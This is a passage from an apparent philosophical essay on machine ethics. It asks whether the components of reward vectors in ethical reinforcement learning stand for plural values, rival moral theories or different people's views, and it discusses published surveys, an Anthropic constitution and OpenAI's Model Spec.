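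to 1, a credence of about 0.98. If the respondents were guessing, her credence should stay at 0.5, and if each had a 60% chance of being wrong, it should fall to about 0.02. The survey result is the same in all three cases, and 0.55 would be the right credence only by coincidence.

A population share can also be far from everyone's trade-off weights. Suppose all 100 people are pluralists who give wellbeing a weight of 0.6 and autonomy 0.4. If the survey asks which of the two matters more, all of them will choose wellbeing. A designer who used the shares as weights would give wellbeing 1 and autonomy 0, and her robot would ignore a value that every respondent holds. The survey would produce the same result if all 100 people were instead undecided, with a credence of 0.7 in the wellbeing theory and 0.3 in the autonomy theory.

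On the disagreement reading, population shares can matter in themselves, but the designer still needs a rule for using them. Majority rule would let the 55 people decide every case. A proportional rule might let the other 45 decide 45% of the cases, and the Gini function would put the most weight on whoever would fare worst. The designer must also decide whose views count, since the opinions of 100 strangers may have little bearing on whether a robot should tell a patient's doctor about the patient's pills.

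Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that theories might have a common scale, which experts could help to find. Researchers might ask experts what an agent should do in various situations under moral uncertainty, then infer the scale from the answers. But an expert's choices would depend on both her credences in the theories and the scale factors, so the researchers would also have to ask for her credences. If the expert were a pluralist, her answers would reflect her trade-off weights, and the researchers could mistake these for an exchange rate between theories.

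### Users, virtues and theories

Deschamps and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, describe a self-driving car whose passenger sets the weights on speed, cost saving and comfort. They also describe the components of the reward vector as moral values that can conflict, as when a crash is unavoidable and the car must consider both its passengers and nearby pedestrians. Elsewhere they suggest each component could encode a virtue.

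These components are all plural values of some kind, but the passenger doesn't have the same authority over all the weights. She can decide how much money her own comfort is worth to her, and nobody else can correct her. If she decides that a pedestrian's safety is worth a tenth of hers, she makes a moral claim that may be false. Deschamps and colleagues recognise that a user's preferences can conflict with the norms an agent ought to follow. They list attention to the user and compliance with norms as separate features of an ethical agent, along with adapting to social change and taking other agents into account. None of the methods they classify has more than two of these four features.

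The survey also cites the view that morality is subjective, varies between cultures and keeps changing. If that is right, a designer who updates the weights after public opinion shifts isn't correcting an error, whereas on the uncertainty reading she would be. The survey doesn't cite Ecoffet and Lehman's work, although it considers how agents trained on different moral theories behave.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose a research programme based on virtue ethics, which focuses on character traits such as honesty and fairness rather than rules or results. They would give each virtue "(or moral value)" its own reward component and use the vector to keep trade-offs visible. An agent could then choose among policies that reach a minimum level on every virtue. This is the pluralist reading, because a good person needs both honesty and fairness.

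Their account of the scaling problem does not clearly distinguish the two readings. They write that a common scale is usually missing when an agent considers several "moral objectives or theories", and cite Ecoffet and Lehman among others. Rival theories may have no common scale, but a moral view that recognises both honesty and fairness can include some idea of how the two compare. A designer who confused the two cases might think she needed a voting system to combine virtues, when she needed to work out her own view of them.

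Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch an architecture that contains whole ethical theories. A "deontic guard" first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A "context router" then selects either a policy trained for virtue or one trained to produce the best overall outcomes. The router chooses based on the situation rather than on credences in the theories, so the use of two policies here does not represent moral uncertainty.

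The architecture makes more sense if the virtue policy and the utilitarian policy are parts of one moral view that applies to different kinds of cases. The guard then resembles what Griffin called a trumping value, since no amount of benefit can justify breaking its rules. On the uncertainty reading, the guard would give one deontological theory absolute priority even if the designer thought that theory was probably false.

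The router would learn from interactions with other agents, and Ghasemi and Crowley suggest training it to value its social reputation. That introduces the disagreement reading, because reputation depends on what others approve of. But a virtuous agent may need to be honest when honesty is unpopular. Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing agents' incentives and partners to test whether their dispositions persist. This could show whether the router had learned honesty or only how to please its current partners.

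Ghasemi and Crowley present this as a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it. They also call for benchmarks built on explicit value choices instead of the assumption that everyone agrees about ideas such as justice and dignity.

### What AI developers' documents describe

Companies that build language models publish documents on how their systems should behave. These documents have to address conflicts between moral considerations, even though they don't define reward vectors.

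Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, and mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. This is close to Ross's picture, in which several considerations bear on a choice and judgement settles it. But the overview of its ethics section refers both to "weighing the values at stake" and to acting well amid "moral uncertainty and disagreement". Anthropic also asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions instead of adopting one fixed framework.

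The two kinds of language are compatible because, in the two-level model, an agent can weigh several values within each moral view and also be unsure which view is correct. The constitution relies on judgement both to weigh values and to handle uncertainty between views, so it includes no numbers that a reader could classify as credences or trade-off weights.

A commentary, *The Claude Constitution’s Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude's conduct as sensible, and notes that the constitution lists values in no particular order. An agent might seek approval across traditions as evidence that an action is right, or as a way of treating people fairly when they disagree. If the traditions share a mistake, the agent might have to depart from the consensus if it is looking for the truth, but not if it is looking for terms that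 everyone could accept.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, treats conflict as a question of authority. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants its models to be useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and that these aims can conflict. The Model Spec balances the trade-offs mainly by telling the model to follow a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this chain determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

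The language of trade-offs is pluralist, but ranking instructions by their source is closer to the disagreement reading, since different parties want different things. The ranking also shows that disagreement can be settled without a vote. A party's rank doesn't depend on how likely it is to be right or how many people belong to it.

### How common the mixing is

Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers confuse values with theories. The closest evidence comes from Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review of papers published before January 2024. They narrowed 605 search results to 62 relevant papers according to one passage and 48 according to another.

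Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the papers don't explicitly state their ethical specification, and most don't say who decides what counts as ethical. They could identify who decides, such as the designer, the user or a human expert, for only 14 works, or 23% to 29% of the sample, depending on which total is correct.

The reviewers therefore had to infer many papers' ethical theories. If a paper encoded rules or norms, they classified it as deontological, and if it didn't, they generally treated it as consequentialist. They put Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2022 paper under deontology, although those researchers wanted a definition of moral value that also suits consequentialism and virtue ethics. They put a 2021 paper by three of the same researchers under consequentialism. These labels show which theory the reviewers thought had most influenced each system, but not whether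 its authors regarded the theories as rivals.

In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues don't record whether reward components stand for values or for theories, so we can't tell from it how many papers state their reading or how many mix the two. The review lists 13 works on multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Rodriguez-Soto is an author of six of them. Many of the systems reviewed add a single ethical reward to a reward for an ordinary task such as making a profit. An agent with these two rewards has to balance ethics against profit, but its vector contains no conflict between two ethical components. The designer has already settled any conflict between moral values or theories when defining the ethical reward.

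Most papers leave some of their ethical assumptions unstated, and several of the papers that discuss what the reward components mean describe them in more than one way. Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to report their assumptions, partly because others who build on a system may repeat its biases without noticing.

### When the distinction makes no difference

A designer could reply that the distinction doesn't matter in practice, because an agent with fixed linear weights makes the same choices on either reading. She might add that she never thought of her weights as credences or trade-offs. She adjusted them until the agent behaved well, and she should only have to answer for how it behaves.

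This is a good defence of some published systems. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' civility agent has fixed weights, one ethical component and no moral dilemmas to resolve, so its training is the same whether or not we call its ethical weight a credence. But the defence doesn't cover SFELLA, which isn't a weighted sum, or Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, whose credences a designer can update. It also doesn't cover an agent that chooses a new policy when the people it serves change, since the designer has to know whether the new people have different preferences or better moral judgement.

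Even with fixed weights, the defence applies only to the agent's choices, and somebody still has to set the weights and justify them afterwards. Suppose the care robot has a weight of 0.7 on wellbeing and 0.3 on autonomy, and the patient asks why it told her doctor about the pills. A pluralist designer could say that the patient's autonomy matters but her health mattered more. A designer who is morally uncertain would have to admit to being 70% sure that the patient's autonomy has no moral importance in itself. A designer who took the weights from a survey could say that 70% of respondents put health first.

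The patient might accept one of these answers and resent the others. She would also need a different argument against each. She could tell the pluralist that the loss of privacy was worse than the robot had assumed, or give the uncertain designer reasons to think that autonomy matters. She could tell the designer with the survey that other people's opinions shouldn't decide her care.

The following questions can help a designer to find out which reading her agent needs.

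| Question | If the components are distinct values | If they are rival theories | If they are different people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would justify changing a weight? | Evidence about how much the value matters | Evidence about which theory is true | A change in who is affected or in how much say they should have |
| Should successful inquiry leave all the weight on one component? | No | Yes, if one of the listed theories is true | No |
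| What makes a unit of one component equal to a unit of another? | The moral view that contains both values | A comparison between the theories, if there is one | A comparison between people, if there is one |
| Must a coin toss beat a compromise if its expected score is higher on every component? | No, because the view may require some of each value every time | Yes, if the theories rank gambles by their expected scores | Only if unanimous preferences between gambles should decide |
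| What does the agent owe when it overrides a component? | Perhaps amends to the person it let down | Nothing, if the theory is false | Perhaps an explanation, or more influence next time |
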